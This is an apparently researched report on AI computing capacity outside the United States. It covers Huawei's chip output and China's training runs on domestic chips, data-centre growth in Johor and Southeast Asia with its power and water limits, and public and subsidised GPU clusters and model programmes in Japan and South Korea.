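The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* also expects Huawei to stay far behind, with its total output falling from 5% of Nvidia's in 2025 to 2% in 2027. It assumed that Huawei would make 800,000 chips in 2025, which it called very aggressive because this was twice the highest public estimate. Epoch AI now thinks Huawei did make that many. This is some evidence that forecasters underestimate Huawei, although foreign parts made much of that output possible.

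TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* (2026) considers a scenario of faster progress, in which SMIC doubles its capacity and Huawei combines smaller pieces of silicon in advanced packages. This would increase the supply of processors, but each package would still need memory. Huawei also compares better with Nvidia on memory bandwidth, which is often more important for inference than arithmetic speed. Using only Chinese HBM, Huawei's output in 2028 would be 3.2% of Nvidia's by memory bandwidth, about three times the figure by arithmetic speed.

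Huawei's longer-term plan is LogicFolding, a way of stacking layers of processor silicon. Huawei reports that its first phone chip to use the method, in 2026, has 54% more transistors per square millimetre. China can still import much of the equipment for stacking, but large AI chips are far harder to stack than phone chips because they run hotter and are more likely to contain defects. Huawei doesn't plan to use the method in an Ascend chip until 2030, while Nvidia reportedly plans stacked chips with denser silicon for 2028.

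According to the LessWrong post, China has a serious chance of overtaking the United States after 2030, because by then it might have built its own advanced lithography machines while American developers run short of electricity. Epoch AI's projections extend only to 2030, so they don't rule this out.

### Which models have developers trained on Chinese chips?

Chinese chips are common in inference, but few developers have used them for a large training run. Blablová and Rahman looked at 130 Chinese language models released between 2017 and 2024 and found that over 90% were trained on Western hardware. The first model reportedly trained entirely on Chinese chips was Spark 3.5, which iFlytek released in January 2024. Huawei has also trained models on its Ascend chips, but as of mid-2025 its disclosed runs had used only several thousand of them.

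Software is a large part of the problem. Developers write programs for Nvidia chips with CUDA, which Nvidia has improved since 2007. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, is about a decade younger, and its users complain of crashes and poor documentation. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia chips. Inference is easier because fewer chips have to work together, and for less time. ByteDance and Tencent have said they plan to use Huawei chips for inference and keep their Nvidia chips for training.

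It is unclear which stages of DeepSeek V4's training, if any, ran on Ascend chips. The finished model could run on Ascends even if none of its training did. Even a developer's claim to have used Ascends in training would be ambiguous, because reinforcement learning includes a great deal of inference. The developer could generate answers on Ascends and still do the initial training and all the weight updates on Nvidia chips.

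The food-delivery company Meituan has made the boldest claim. It says that it trained a model with one trillion parameters on 50,000 Chinese accelerators, a claim whose plausibility Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines. The amount of computation is not an obstacle. Suppose every parameter were active and the model trained on 15 trillion tokens:

6 × 10^12 × 15 × 10^12 = 9 × 10^25 FLOP

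If the accelerators were as fast as the Ascend 910C and reached 30% utilisation, they would finish training in about three months. A mixture-of-experts model would take much less time. It is harder to know whether 50,000 Chinese chips could work together reliably for long enough. If Meituan's account is accurate, developers have solved much of the problem that stopped DeepSeek. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* also reports that Chinese chips are beginning to power training runs.

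Government policy still favours dividing training and inference between Nvidia and Chinese chips. According to a July 2026 report in The Information, Chinese officials told companies that they could get permission to buy limited numbers of H200s for training, but wanted them to use Chinese chips first for inference.

### Eastern Data, Western Compute, and the Horinger campus

China's demand for computing is concentrated in its eastern cities, while land and electricity are cheaper in the west. In 2022 the government launched the "Eastern Data, Western Compute" programme to build more data centres in the west and connect them to users in the east. *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) reports a target of 300 exaflop/s of national capacity at 32-bit precision in 2025. This target covers ordinary computing as well as AI, so it can't be compared directly with the H100e estimates. A year into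 the programme, China had 633 large data centres, 14 national supercomputing centres and 60 "intelligent computing" centres, the Chinese term for sites built for AI.

Huawei's Horinger campus in Inner Mongolia is in one of the programme's designated areas. Construction began in October 2023, and Epoch AI has tracked it by satellite. The first building was running by June 2025 with 19,000 H100e. Two more opened in 2026, raising the total to 41,000 in May and 81,000 in August. Colossus 2 added over four times that amount between August and November 2026. Horinger holds less than a tenth of the compute Huawei had produced by then, so most Ascend chips must be at other sites.

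The change of chip could make the campus less power-efficient. A further building, due in early 2028, reportedly has room for 100,000 Ascend 950s. Epoch AI expects it to add about 37,000 H100e and 135 megawatts, or 270 H100e per megawatt, compared with 476 for the campus today. This somewhat understates the 950's performance, because the chip can also work with 4-bit numbers at twice its 8-bit speed. Even so, Huawei's chips would need much more electricity per unit of 8-bit compute, while Nvidia's newer chips need less.

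In these estimates, Epoch AI counts only 76% of each building's chip capacity because companies have reportedly filled about 76% of the racks in the surrounding Horinger New Area. That rate is local, so it doesn't measure how much of the national programme's capacity is idle. It also doesn't measure how much the installed chips are used, since an occupied rack can hold idle chips.

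## Why do foreign companies put AI clusters in Malaysia and its neighbours?

Chinese developers who can't get enough chips at home can rent them abroad, mostly in Southeast Asia. The best-known sites are in Johor, where American cloud companies are also expanding. Johor had land and electricity available when neighbouring Singapore was short of both.

### From Singapore to Johor

Singapore was the region's first data-centre hub, with good submarine cable links but little room. In 2019 it stopped issuing permits for new data centres because of an electricity shortage, and the pause lasted until 2022, according to ServerNews' *По бумагам всё чисто*. Since then it has allowed only a few projects, through two limited rounds of tenders described in Eco-Business' *Singapore sets Southeast Asia's first binding data centre rules*. Four companies won capacity in the first round, in 2023.

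Johor took much of the demand that Singapore turned away. Industrial electricity in Malaysia costs at most half as much as in Singapore. A July 2026 report by the credit rating agency S&P, covered in The Business Times' *Malaysia data centre boom enters ‘reset mode’ as resource, funding realities bite*, found that a project there can get its power approved in as little as 12 months, compared with three to five years in the main Asia-Pacific hubs. An analyst quoted in Nikkei Asia's *Malaysia's data center boom* said that Johor had built more than 900 megawatts of data centre capacity in three years, while Singapore took 12 to 14 years to build that much. Operators in Johor can still reach Singapore's networks by overland cable. Being close to Singapore probably matters more for cloud services and inference than for training, which could take place almost anywhere with enough power.

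DayOne, which operates the Nusajaya campus, grew out of this spillover. It began in 2022 as the international arm of GDS, a Chinese data-centre company, and became independent in 2025. It opened its first Southeast Asian data centre at Nusajaya Tech Park in 2023. DayOne plans for Singapore, Johor and the nearby Indonesian island of Batam as one region, with Singapore providing network connections, Johor cheap land and power, and Batam room to expand. 凤凰网's *字节的算力供应商，要IPO了* (2026) reports that DayOne claims about 33% of the data-centre market in the three places, measured by the capacity customers have booked. Hsiao's *DayOne doubles Johor data center financing to MYR30 billion* (2026) reports that in October 2026 seven banks doubled the company's financing for Johor to 30 billion ringgit (about $7.3 billion).

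The customers are mainly large American and Chinese companies. Google plans to spend $15 billion on data centres and cloud operations in Malaysia over two years, according to The Straits Times' *Data centres to double Malaysian electricity demand by 2050*. Johor's state government puts the investment by TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, at more than 29.5 billion ringgit (Malay Mail's *Johor looks to lock in ByteDance’s long-term commitment after China talks* (2026)). Alibaba opened its third data centre in Johor in November 2026. SemiAnalysis estimates that Chinese cloud companies rent about 4 gigawatts of capacity outside China and will double that by 2029 (ServerNews' *ByteDance заняла пятую часть мощностей дата-центров в КНР*).

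Chinese companies put clusters in the region partly to use Nvidia chips that they can't import into China, and also to serve customers outside China. ByteDance earns about a quarter of its revenue abroad, and part of its capacity in Johor runs ordinary video and shopping services.

### Who controls what

A cluster in Johor usually involves at least four parties:

| Party | Example | What it controls |
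|---|---|---|
| Landowner | Paragon Globe | The site, until it sells |
| Data-centre operator | DayOne | Buildings, cooling, power supply and physical access |
| Chip owner | Aolani | Who may use the chips, and on what terms |
| Tenant | ByteDance | The jobs it runs and the models it trains |

In June 2026 the property company Paragon Globe agreed to sell DayOne 65 acres near Nusajaya Tech Park for 398 million ringgit, subject to planning approval (Oladimeji, 2026, *DayOne to Acquire 65-Acre Johor Land Parcel from Malaysia’s Paragon Globe*).

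DayOne rents out space, power and cooling by the megawatt, and its customers install their own servers. Leases typically run for 10 to 15 years, and customers must pay whether or not they use the capacity (杨, 2026, *数据中心建造商 DayOne 冲刺纳斯达克*). A customer may use its chips itself or rent them to someone else, so the building's operator may not know who the final user is.

The prospectus that DayOne filed in October 2026 partly describes those customers. The Business Times' *Singapore data centre operator DayOne opts for US IPO* reports that ten customers have booked about 1.4 gigawatts in Johor. One unnamed customer with a leading short-video platform supplied 69.2% of DayOne's revenue across all countries in the first half of 2026. The Information, a technology news site, identified it as ByteDance. Oracle came second with about 15%. Because these shares are company-wide and DayOne has at least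 two campuses in Johor, they don't show who owns or uses the chips at Nusajaya.

A deal that the Wall Street Journal reported in 2026 shows the last two parties more clearly. According to Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator*, Aivres would supply about 36,000 Nvidia B200 chips, worth around $2.5 billion, to the cloud company Aolani. Aolani would own and operate them in Malaysia, and ByteDance would rent them. Measured by 16-bit speed, the chips amount to about 82,000 H100-equivalents, as much as Huawei's entire Horinger campus.

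Aolani says its customers don't own the chips or have any claim on them, according to The Decoder's *Bytedance secures access to Nvidia Blackwell cluster in Malaysia*. That is true of most rented compute, but it shows little about who has more bargaining power. Aolani had only about $100 million of hardware at the time, and it isn't clear who is paying for the expansion. A small cloud company with one very large customer probably can't refuse that customer much. In October 2026, Aolani signed letters of intent for another 500 megawatts in Malaysia, starting in the second half of 2027 (Xinhua's *Singapore firm plans for up to 500MW AI data center capacity* (2026)).

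Operators and governments can still cut off a tenant's access. Bridge, another operator in Johor, removed Megaspeed from its Malaysian buildings after the company was suspected of breaking US sanctions. Nvidia said the Aolani deal complied with US rules, but since 19 November 2026 data centres that supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies have needed a US licence, and they have 90 days to obtain one.

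### What Malaysia gains

Data centres made up 123.5 billion ringgit, or 35.2%, of the investment Malaysia approved between January and September 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule*. But approvals are only plans, and much of the money will buy imported equipment. Epoch AI estimates that Nusajaya alone has a capital cost of $17.9 billion, more than twice DayOne's bank financing for all of Johor. This is probably because most of that cost is for chips, which DayOne doesn't buy.

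The effect on the economy is smaller. ServerNews, citing the Taiwanese outlet DigiTimes, reports that the industry's direct contribution to GDP rose from 0.9 billion ringgit in 2021 to 14.1 billion in 2025. The 2025 figure is less than 1% of Malaysia's GDP. Employment should grow sevenfold to almost 31,000 by 2030, which implies a starting figure of about 4,400.

Malaysia's central bank estimates that entry-level data-centre jobs pay 3,000–7,000 ringgit a month, compared with a national median of about 2,793. DayOne also plans to train more than 1,000 engineers at a centre in Johor, according to TechNode Global. But factories employ far more people for the same investment, and Malaysia gives up some tax revenue because its investment agency offers tax breaks to attract data centres.

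### Does hosting a cluster give a country access to it?

Supporters of the boom expect benefits beyond construction and jobs. Jabez Tan of the consultancy Structure Research argues that a data-centre hub attracts submarine cables and further investment, as happened in Singapore. Johor's chief minister, Onn Hafiz Ghazi, has told ByteDance that the state wants to be a strategic partner, not just a place for infrastructure. Aolani says its new capacity will serve local demand as well as global customers.

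Peter Wu, who runs the supercomputer company Taiwan AI Cloud, told Nikkei Asia that foreign companies choose Malaysia because it is cheap, and that he had seen little demand for GPUs from Malaysia's own government and businesses. Wu sees more value in "sovereign AI", in which a government pays for compute that local companies and researchers can use.

The sceptics have the better case on access. A Malaysian start-up that wants to use chips in Johor needs a contract with their owner, just as it would for chips in Virginia, and being nearby gives it hardly any advantage. Large customers also commit to much of the capacity years in advance, and the Malaysian government often doesn't know who they are. In November 2026 the trade minister said operators had not yet given his ministry details about their customers in China.

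The host country has bargaining power because it controls land, electricity, water and permits. Malaysia could ask for a share of each cluster's compute in return for a power connection, but the conditions that ministers described in October and November 2026 concern energy, water and disclosure. Taking over a foreign cluster would be much riskier than bargaining, because Malaysia depends on the United States for new chips.

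Local ownership is a more direct way to give local developers access to computing power. The Malaysian utility group YTL is building an AI data centre in Johor with Nvidia servers and wants it to support the country's sovereign AI plans, which include developing its own AI systems. YTL can decide to serve local developers, but it will also need enough paying customers to cover its costs.

### Indonesia and Thailand

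Batam, in Indonesia, is close to Singapore, like Johor, and developers treat the three as one market. But most of Indonesia's data centre construction is around Jakarta, which had 395 megawatts under construction in mid-2026. ByteDance was reportedly also considering a cluster of more than 7,000 B200s in Indonesia.

Thailand is growing faster. Capacity under construction in Bangkok rose 148% in the first half of 2026, to 859 megawatts, more than in Johor. ByteDance has booked capacity from DayOne in Thailand too. Both countries have more land and larger populations than Malaysia, so they could attract some of its future projects, especially if Johor runs short of electricity or water.

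### How much companies are building

The property consultancy Cushman & Wakefield put the Asia-Pacific data centre pipeline at 26.5 gigawatts in the first half of 2026, the most widely quoted figure for the region. Only 4.8 gigawatts of that was under construction, and the rest was planned (Tarre, 2026, *Asia Pacific data centre pipeline hits record 26.5GW*). Malaysia had 1,039 megawatts under construction, including 602 in Johor, and Southeast Asia had about half of the regional total. Developers finished 1.4 gigawatts in those six months. At that rate, completing the pipeline would take more than nine years.

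These figures cover data centres of every kind. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) estimates that the Asia-Pacific outside China will have about 15 gigawatts in operation at the end of 2026, and China more than 24. If the 15 gigawatts held AI chips at the density of Nusajaya, they would hold about 18.5 million H100-equivalents, about five times as many as all countries except the United States and China had in total at the end of 2025. Most of the 15 gigawatts must therefore serve other purposes. AI probably has a larger share of the pipeline, but the consultancy's totals don't separate it.

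Malaysia's official figures show how much depends on the stage at which one counts a project:

| What the figure counts | Megawatts | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum demand of all 117 approved data centres | 23,500 | November 2026 |
| Approved electricity supply | 12,300 | August 2026 |
| Supply under contract | 2,346 | August 2026 |
| Actual use | 1,374 | August 2026 |

The Straits Times' *Strict environmental conditions imposed on data centres, says Malaysian PM Anwar* gives the first figure, The Star's *12.3GW energy capacity approved for data centres as of August, Parliament told* (2026) gives the second, and Lianhe Zaobao's *马国拟定数据中心自行供应水电条例* gives the last two. Actual use is 6% of the largest figure. Of the 117 approved data centres, 55 were operating.

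UEM Sunrise and Logos cancelled a 350-megawatt data centre project in Johor in 2025, a year after announcing it. Several analysts told Nikkei Asia that operators were building before they had tenants, but an analyst at Bank of America thought there was still too little capacity. Regional data for 2026 give some support to the Bank of America analyst's view, since the share of empty space in shared data centres fell from 10.9% to 10.3% even as more opened.

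### Electricity

Malaysia's data centres used an average of 405 megawatts in 2024 and 710 in 2025, according to government figures in CNA's *Peninsular Malaysia power use seen up 4.9% in 2027*. By August 2026 they were using almost twice the 2025 level. Their share of the country's electricity averaged 7% for the year but reached a record 9.3% in one hot week that month, because cooling systems had to work harder (The Straits Times' *Malaysian data centres guzzle more power as temperatures soar*).

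Official forecasts of electricity demand from Malaysia's data centres conflict. In October 2026 Parliament heard that their maximum demand would reach 8.39 gigawatts by 2030, while a budget report that month gave 12.9 gigawatts for the same year. In November the energy ministry projected that data centres would account for 21% of a total demand of 49.8 gigawatts in 2050, or about 10.5 gigawatts, which is less than the budget report forecast for 2030. A written reply from the energy minister, reported in *Data Centre Electricity Demand In Malaysia Projected To Surge To 31%*, put the share at 31% as early as 2035. The forecasts may differ because some assume that developers will build most of what they have proposed and others assume they will build less.

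Malaysia expects to add no gas-fired capacity in 2026 or 2027 but needs 9 gigawatts more by 2032, partly to replace coal plants. S&P reports that a worldwide shortage of gas turbines has already delayed some projects. Spare generating capacity in Peninsular Malaysia fell to 25% in 2025, still within the range S&P considers comfortable.

Unused connections are a problem too, because the grid must hold capacity for data centres that may never need it. Operators now have to declare their demand each year and pay 8.50 ringgit a month for each kilowatt of shortfall if they use less than 85% of it in their first four years. This penalty looks small. Suppose an operator declares 100 megawatts and uses 58.5%, the national average in August. If the penalty applies to the gap below 85%:

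(85,000 − 58,500) kW × 8.50 ringgit ≈ 225,000 ringgit a month, or about $55,000

A company spending billions of dollars on chips would hardly notice that. The rise in electricity prices, an estimated 5–15% for data centres, should matter more.

On 28 October 2026, Malaysia's energy minister, Fadillah Yusof, told Parliament that the data-centre sector must get at least 30% of its energy from renewable sources. The Energy Commission is writing detailed guidelines, which will also cover sites that generate their own power. Operators can buy renewable electricity directly from private producers, and they must have backup generators to relieve the grid when supplies are tight (Malaysiakini's *政府拟数据中心能源指南，鼓励自发电减少依赖电网*). In November, the government announced a separate wholesale electricity market for large users, to protect supplies for households and factories.

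### Water

Many data centres cool their equipment by evaporating water. By late 2025, Johor was rejecting new applications that relied on liquid cooling because its water supply system could not meet demand. This particularly affects AI clusters, because their dense racks often need liquid cooling. The state also limits data centres to 1.4 litres of water for each kilowatt-hour their computers consume, a ratio called water usage effectiveness. Malaysia's national guideline is 2.2 litres.

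In late 2025 Johor had 5.3 gigawatts of operating, unfinished and approved data centres. If all of that were IT power running at full load, and every site just met the limit, they would use:

5.3 million kW × 24 hours × 1.4 litres ≈ 180 million litres a day

This is about 6% of the 3 billion litres of treated water a day that Johor plans to supply by 2030. The state could probably supply this much over time, but the demand is concentrated in a few districts and may come before the new supply is ready. The first phase of three new water facilities should open by June 2027, while reservoirs can take up to eight years to build. S&P expects treated water to remain scarce until the late 2020s.

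Reclaimed water can reduce the pressure on drinking water supplies. The Chinese company ZDATA opened a data centre in Gelang Patah, Johor, in March 2026 that cools its equipment entirely with treated wastewater. *ZDATA’s RM8 Billion Johor AI Data Centre Earns Malaysia’s First GreenRE Platinum* (Kamel, 2026) reports that the water comes from two nearby treatment plants, not the public drinking supply.

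Local opposition may matter as much as the physical limits. *Malaysia's resource anxiety tests Asia's fastest data center build-out* (Jim and Azhar, 2026) describes protests against a complex in southern Johor as the first of their kind in the country. In Selangor, Malaysia's richest state, the burden on nearby communities has become a political issue. The trade ministry was considering 24 new applications in late October 2026 and said it would first check whether each site had enough water and electricity.

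## What are Japan and South Korea building?

Japan and South Korea both run large public supercomputers and want their own AI models, but neither has a cluster close to the size of the leading American ones. Both governments buy chips for research, subsidise domestic cloud companies and give model developers computing time. South Korea has the larger target, 260,000 Nvidia GPUs, most of them for private companies. In November 2026 its government said it had secured about 21,000 for public use.

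### Japan's public research machines

Japan's main public machine for AI is ABCI 3.0, which the National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST) opened near Tokyo in January 2025. It has 6,128 Nvidia H200s, or about 6,100 H100e, which is about 1% of the compute of the DayOne Nusajaya campus in Malaysia. AIST rents time on it to companies, universities and public institutes. Universities also have smaller machines, such as the Institute of Science Tokyo's TSUBAME4.0, with 960 H100s.

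FugakuNEXT, the successor to Fugaku, should be much larger. Riken is developing it with Fujitsu and Nvidia and aims to have it running in Kobe around 2030. Press reports in 2025 put the cost at about 110 billion yen ($750 million). Riken's target is at least 600 exaflop/s at 8 bits, but that figure assumes sparsity, so the usable speed is about half:

300 × 10^18 ÷ (1.979 × 10^15) ≈ 150,000 H100e

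That is 25 times as much as ABCI 3.0, but a tenth of what Colossus 2 already had in November 2026. Riken plans to keep the machine within about 40 megawatts, roughly what Fugaku uses, which is too little power for a system the size of a commercial AI campus.

Japan has changed its policy on chips for FugakuNEXT. Fujitsu made all of Fugaku's processors, but FugakuNEXT will combine Fujitsu's general-purpose processors with Nvidia GPUs, which will do nearly all the AI work.

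### Japan's subsidised and private clusters

Most of the AI chips that Japan's government has helped pay for belong to companies, which sell access to them. In April 2024 the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) offered five cloud providers up to 72.5 billion yen under an economic security law that treats cloud computing as a critical supply. Sakura Internet got the largest share, up to 50.1 billion yen, followed by KDDI with 10.2 billion. Highreso, Rutilea and GMO Internet shared the rest. A month later METI offered SoftBank up to 42.1 billion yen.

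SoftBank had more than 10,000 Nvidia GPUs by July 2025, including about 4,000 Blackwells. It reported a combined speed of 13.7 exaflop/s, which is consistent with the chips' 16-bit ratings. That is equivalent to about 14,000 H100s, more than twice the capacity of ABCI 3.0. SoftBank's subsidiary SB Intuitions has first use of the GPUs, to develop Japanese language models with up to 460 billion parameters. Other companies and research institutes can rent capacity.

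Sakura Internet started with 2,000 H100s in Hokkaido in 2024 and plans to reach 18.9 exaflop/s by March 2028, about the computing power of 19,000 H100s.

| Project | Kind | AI chips or speed | Public money | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABCI 3.0 | Public research | 6,128 H200s | Publicly funded | Operating since January 2025 |
| FugakuNEXT | Public research | About 150,000 H100e | About 110 billion yen | In development, for about 2030 |
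| SoftBank | Subsidised commercial | Over 10,000 GPUs | Up to 42.1 billion yen | Operating (July 2025) |
| Sakura Internet | Subsidised commercial | 18.9 exaflop/s | Up to 50.1 billion yen | Partly operating since 2024, target March 2028 |

Much of the unsubsidised capacity probably belongs to American companies. In 2024 Amazon announced 2.26 trillion yen of cloud investment in Japan by 2027, Oracle more than $8 billion over ten years, and Microsoft $2.9 billion over two years. Amazon's figure is about 20 times the METI subsidies above combined. These sums pay for cloud services of every kind, and the announcements don't give chip counts for Japan.

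### Compute for Japanese model developers

METI and its research funding agency, NEDO, started GENIAC in February 2024 to help start-ups that can't afford to rent subsidised clusters. The programme pays for developers' computing time for several months. It supported ten developers in the first round, 20 in the second and 24 in the third, which began in mid-2025.

The largest models from the first round had 100 to 172 billion parameters. Preferred Elements trained PLaMo-100B on 2 trillion tokens, and Stockmark trained a model of the same size on 0.9 trillion. The National Institute of Informatics began training its 172-billion-parameter model, LLM-jp-3, on GENIAC compute and finished it with other public funding. Training LLM-jp-3 took about 2 × 10^24 FLOP, by the rule of six operations per parameter per token. That is 70 times as much as Fugaku-LLM took, but one-fiftieth of the 10^26 FLOP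 in the earlier worked example.

GENIAC let developers build on existing models. ABEJA, for example, continued training Mixtral, an open model from the French company Mistral. This costs much less than training from scratch and can still improve a model's Japanese considerably. METI spread its money over dozens of projects, including models for driving and other specialised uses, so no single developer got a large cluster.

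Japan has since moved towards a single large project. In December 2025 Japanese media reported that the government planned to spend about 1 trillion yen over five years on a trillion-parameter model. SoftBank and Preferred Networks were to help set up a new company to build it.

### HANGANG

South Korea's newest public machine is HANGANG, at the Korea Institute of Science and Technology Information (KISTI) in Daejeon. It cost 382.5 billion won ($276 million) and has 8,496 GPUs, according to The Korea Times' *Korea unveils $276 mil. 'Hangang' supercomputer* (2026). If nearly all of these are Nvidia GH200s, which combine an H100-class GPU with a CPU, HANGANG has about 8,500 H100e, somewhat more than ABCI 3.0.

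KISTI held a launch ceremony for Hangang on 2 November 2026, but the machine is still in trial operation. The Korea Times reports that full service will start on 16 December, while Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea's sixth national supercomputer, Hangang, begins running* gives 14 December. Both dates are several months later than KISTI's end-of-July target, reported in March in ZDNet Korea's *KISTI-엔비디아, 과학 AI 파운데이션 모델 공동개발 나선다* (2026).

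HANGANG is mainly for science. Its predecessor, Nurion, supported 1,730 research projects in eight years, and HANGANG will take over work such as weather forecasting and car crash simulations. Universities, public institutes and companies can use it. KISTI and Nvidia also plan to train AI models on it for biology, materials, earth science and semiconductors.

### The subsidised GPUs and the national computing centre

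For commercial AI, South Korea's government pays cloud companies to buy and run GPUs and then assigns much of the capacity itself. It has done this twice, as 최 (2026), in *정부, 초당 '3경 5000조번 연산' 베라루빈 등 최신 GPU 1만장 공급*, reports. In 2025 it spent 1.5 trillion won on 13,000 GPUs. In June 2026 it chose Naver Cloud, Samsung SDS and Elice Group to buy another 9,704 for 2.08 trillion won:

| Operator | Nvidia B300 | Nvidia Vera Rubin |
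|---|---|---|
| Naver Cloud | 3,112 | 1,008 |
| Samsung SDS | 2,016 | 1,008 |
| Elice Group | 2,560 | 0 |

The cost per GPU rose from about 115 million won to 214 million. The ministry blames higher prices for memory and storage, but the newer chips are also faster. Vera Rubin, Nvidia's successor to Blackwell, can do about 35 quadrillion operations a second with 4-bit numbers. With 8-bit numbers it should reach about half that, nearly nine times the speed of an H100.

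NHN Cloud's 4,080-GPU cluster is the largest subsidised cluster for which a builder has given a size. According to *엠키스코어, 국가 AI 프로젝트로 슈퍼컴 'TOP 500' 2건 등재… 누적 9건 기록*, one of the companies that built it calls it South Korea's largest single cluster. The government's GPUs are therefore spread over several sites, and a developer can't train one model on all of them.

South Korea began building its national AI computing centre on 3 August 2026 in Haenam, in the far south-west of the country. Herald Business' *National AI computing center to break ground in Haenam on Monday* reports that the centre will cost 2.4 trillion won ($1.7 billion) and have 15,000 GPUs by 2028 and 50,000 by 2030. A joint venture of the government and a group of companies led by Samsung SDS will run it. *해남서 '국가AI컴퓨팅센터' 착공⋯AI고속도로 구축 본격화* (안, 2026) reports that the group was the only bidder and plans to offer some capacity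 from an existing Samsung SDS data centre in 2027.

The centre is for start-ups, smaller companies, universities and research institutes, and will offer vouchers and discounts to those that can't afford their own hardware. *삼성SDS, 2.5조원 규모 국가 AI 컴퓨팅센터 착공* describes the 15,000 chips as a mix of GPUs and NPUs (non-GPU AI chips, which several Korean companies design). SBS's *젠슨 황 없는 엔비디아…한국 GPU 26만 장 공급 약속 유지* describes all 15,000 as Nvidia GPUs.

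The 2030 figure is hard to reconcile with the centre's power supply. The site will start with 40 megawatts and grow to 80, or 1.6 kilowatts for each of 50,000 GPUs. An H100 needs about that much, including its share of the server, network and cooling, but a Blackwell chip needs more. The centre will either get more power, include many low-power chips in the 50,000, or count each fast chip as several.

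### How many of the 260,000 GPUs have arrived?

Nvidia and the South Korean government announced the plan for 260,000 GPUs at a summit in Gyeongju in October 2025. EconoTimes' *South Korea’s Bae Says Nvidia Reaffirmed 260,000-GPU Plan* (2026) reports that about 50,000 were for public projects and over 200,000 for companies. Nvidia originally said that Samsung, SK Group and Hyundai Motor Group would each get up to about 50,000 and Naver about 60,000, over several years.

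If every chip were a B200, the whole plan would come to about 590,000 H100e, roughly as much as the Nusajaya campus.

The science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, gave the most recent count on 13 November 2026, a day after Jensen Huang's resignation as Nvidia's chief executive raised doubts about the deliveries. Bae said the government had secured about 21,000 of the 35,000 GPUs it is buying directly and would receive the other 14,000 by early 2027 (안, 2026, *배경훈 부총리 "젠슨 황 사임에도 GPU 공급·협력 계속"*). The remaining 15,000 public GPUs are the Haenam centre's.

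Bae converted these figures into B200-equivalents, so one Vera Rubin counts as several. The 13,000 GPUs of 2025 were Blackwells and older chips, so they can't amount to much more than 13,000 B200s, and HANGANG would add fewer than 4,000. The other 4,000 or so must come from elsewhere, perhaps the 2026 purchase, and operators may not have received them all, even though they are counted as "secured".

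Only 10,000 GPUs from the 2025 budget are certain to have arrived. On 9 November the vice minister, Ryu Je-myung, said that they were in use, according to CNA's *South Korea says Nvidia issues won't affect contracted GPU supplies* (2026). Public deliveries by mid-November were therefore probably between 10,000 and 21,000 B200-equivalents, or 4–8% of the 260,000. The ministry's figures don't cover the private orders, so the national total could be much higher.

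| Project | Kind | AI chips | Cost (won) | Status, early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HANGANG | Public research | 8,496 | 382.5 billion | Trial operation |
| 2025 GPU purchase | Subsidised commercial | 13,000 | 1.5 trillion | Operating, at least 10,000 in use |
| 2026 GPU purchase | Subsidised commercial | 9,704 | 2.08 trillion | Deliveries expected by early 2027 |
| Haenam centre | Public-private | 15,000, later 50,000 | 2.4 trillion | Under construction |
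| Company orders | Private | Over 200,000 | Not given | Announced, deliveries unknown |

### South Korea's model competition

In June 2025 South Korea's government started a competition to build national foundation models, large general-purpose models that others can adapt. The goal was to reach at least 95% of the performance of the world's leading models, according to The Korea Times' *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint* (2026). The government chose five teams and planned to eliminate some at each stage so that the remaining teams would get more compute.

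In the first cut, in January 2026, the government eliminated the teams of Naver Cloud and the game company NC's AI subsidiary, as Korea JoongAng Daily's *Naver, NC consortiums eliminated from gov't AI foundation model competition* (2026) reports. It had planned to drop only one team. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea’s homegrown AI model race moves ahead with three firms* (2026) links Naver's removal to allegations that its model used foreign technology. The government then offered one extra place, but neither eliminated company wanted it. The start-up Motif Technologies joined for the second stage.

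In August the ministry eliminated Motif and kept LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage, as Lee (2026), in *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut in national AI*, reports. This was controversial because Motif had the best score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests of a model's abilities:

| Team | Index score, August 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|
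| Motif Technologies | 47 | Eliminated |
| Upstage | 37 | Advanced |
| SK Telecom | 35 | Advanced |
| LG AI Research | 31 | Advanced |

The index was only part of the assessment, and Motif came last overall. *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination* (Lee, 2026) reports that Motif filed an objection and asked for the detailed scores, while the ministry defended its weighting. In October, only the three other teams remained in the competition. The large gap in test scores makes the result hard to defend if the goal was to match the world's best models, though a jury can reasonably consider other factors. Two days after the cut, Bae praised Motif's performance and said that practical use now mattered more than scores (서, 2026, *배경훈 부총리 "GPU만 꽂는 데이터센터 안돼...국산 NPU 실증·글로벌 진출 지원*).

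### How much compute the teams had

Each team trained on a few hundred GPUs. SK Telecom's *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a budget of 512 B200s for about 70 days. The model has 688 billion parameters, of which 33 billion are active, and SK Telecom trained it on 8.5 trillion tokens:

6 × 33 × 10^9 × 8.5 × 10^12 ≈ 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP

The cluster of 100,000 H100s in the earlier example could do this in about 12 hours. SK Telecom had 16.2 trillion tokens of text but not enough time or chips to train on them all, so it picked the half it expected to improve the model most.

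Upstage had a similar budget. It planned its first model around 480 B200s, three months and 20 trillion tokens, according to the *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026). For the second, it used half as many tokens and chose them more carefully.

The Korean models and the larger GENIAC ones used strikingly similar amounts of compute:

| Model | Country | Total parameters | Active parameters | Tokens | Training compute (FLOP) |
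|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLaMo-100B | Japan | 100 billion | 100 billion | 2 trillion | 1.2 × 10^24 |
| LLM-jp-3 172B | Japan | 172 billion | 172 billion | 2.1 trillion | 2.2 × 10^24 |
| Solar Open | South Korea | 102 billion | 12 billion | 20 trillion | 1.4 × 10^24 |
| Solar Open 2 | South Korea | 250 billion | 15 billion | 10 trillion | 0.9 × 10^24 |
| A.X K2 | South Korea | 688 billion | 33 billion | 8.5 trillion | 1.7 × 10^24 |

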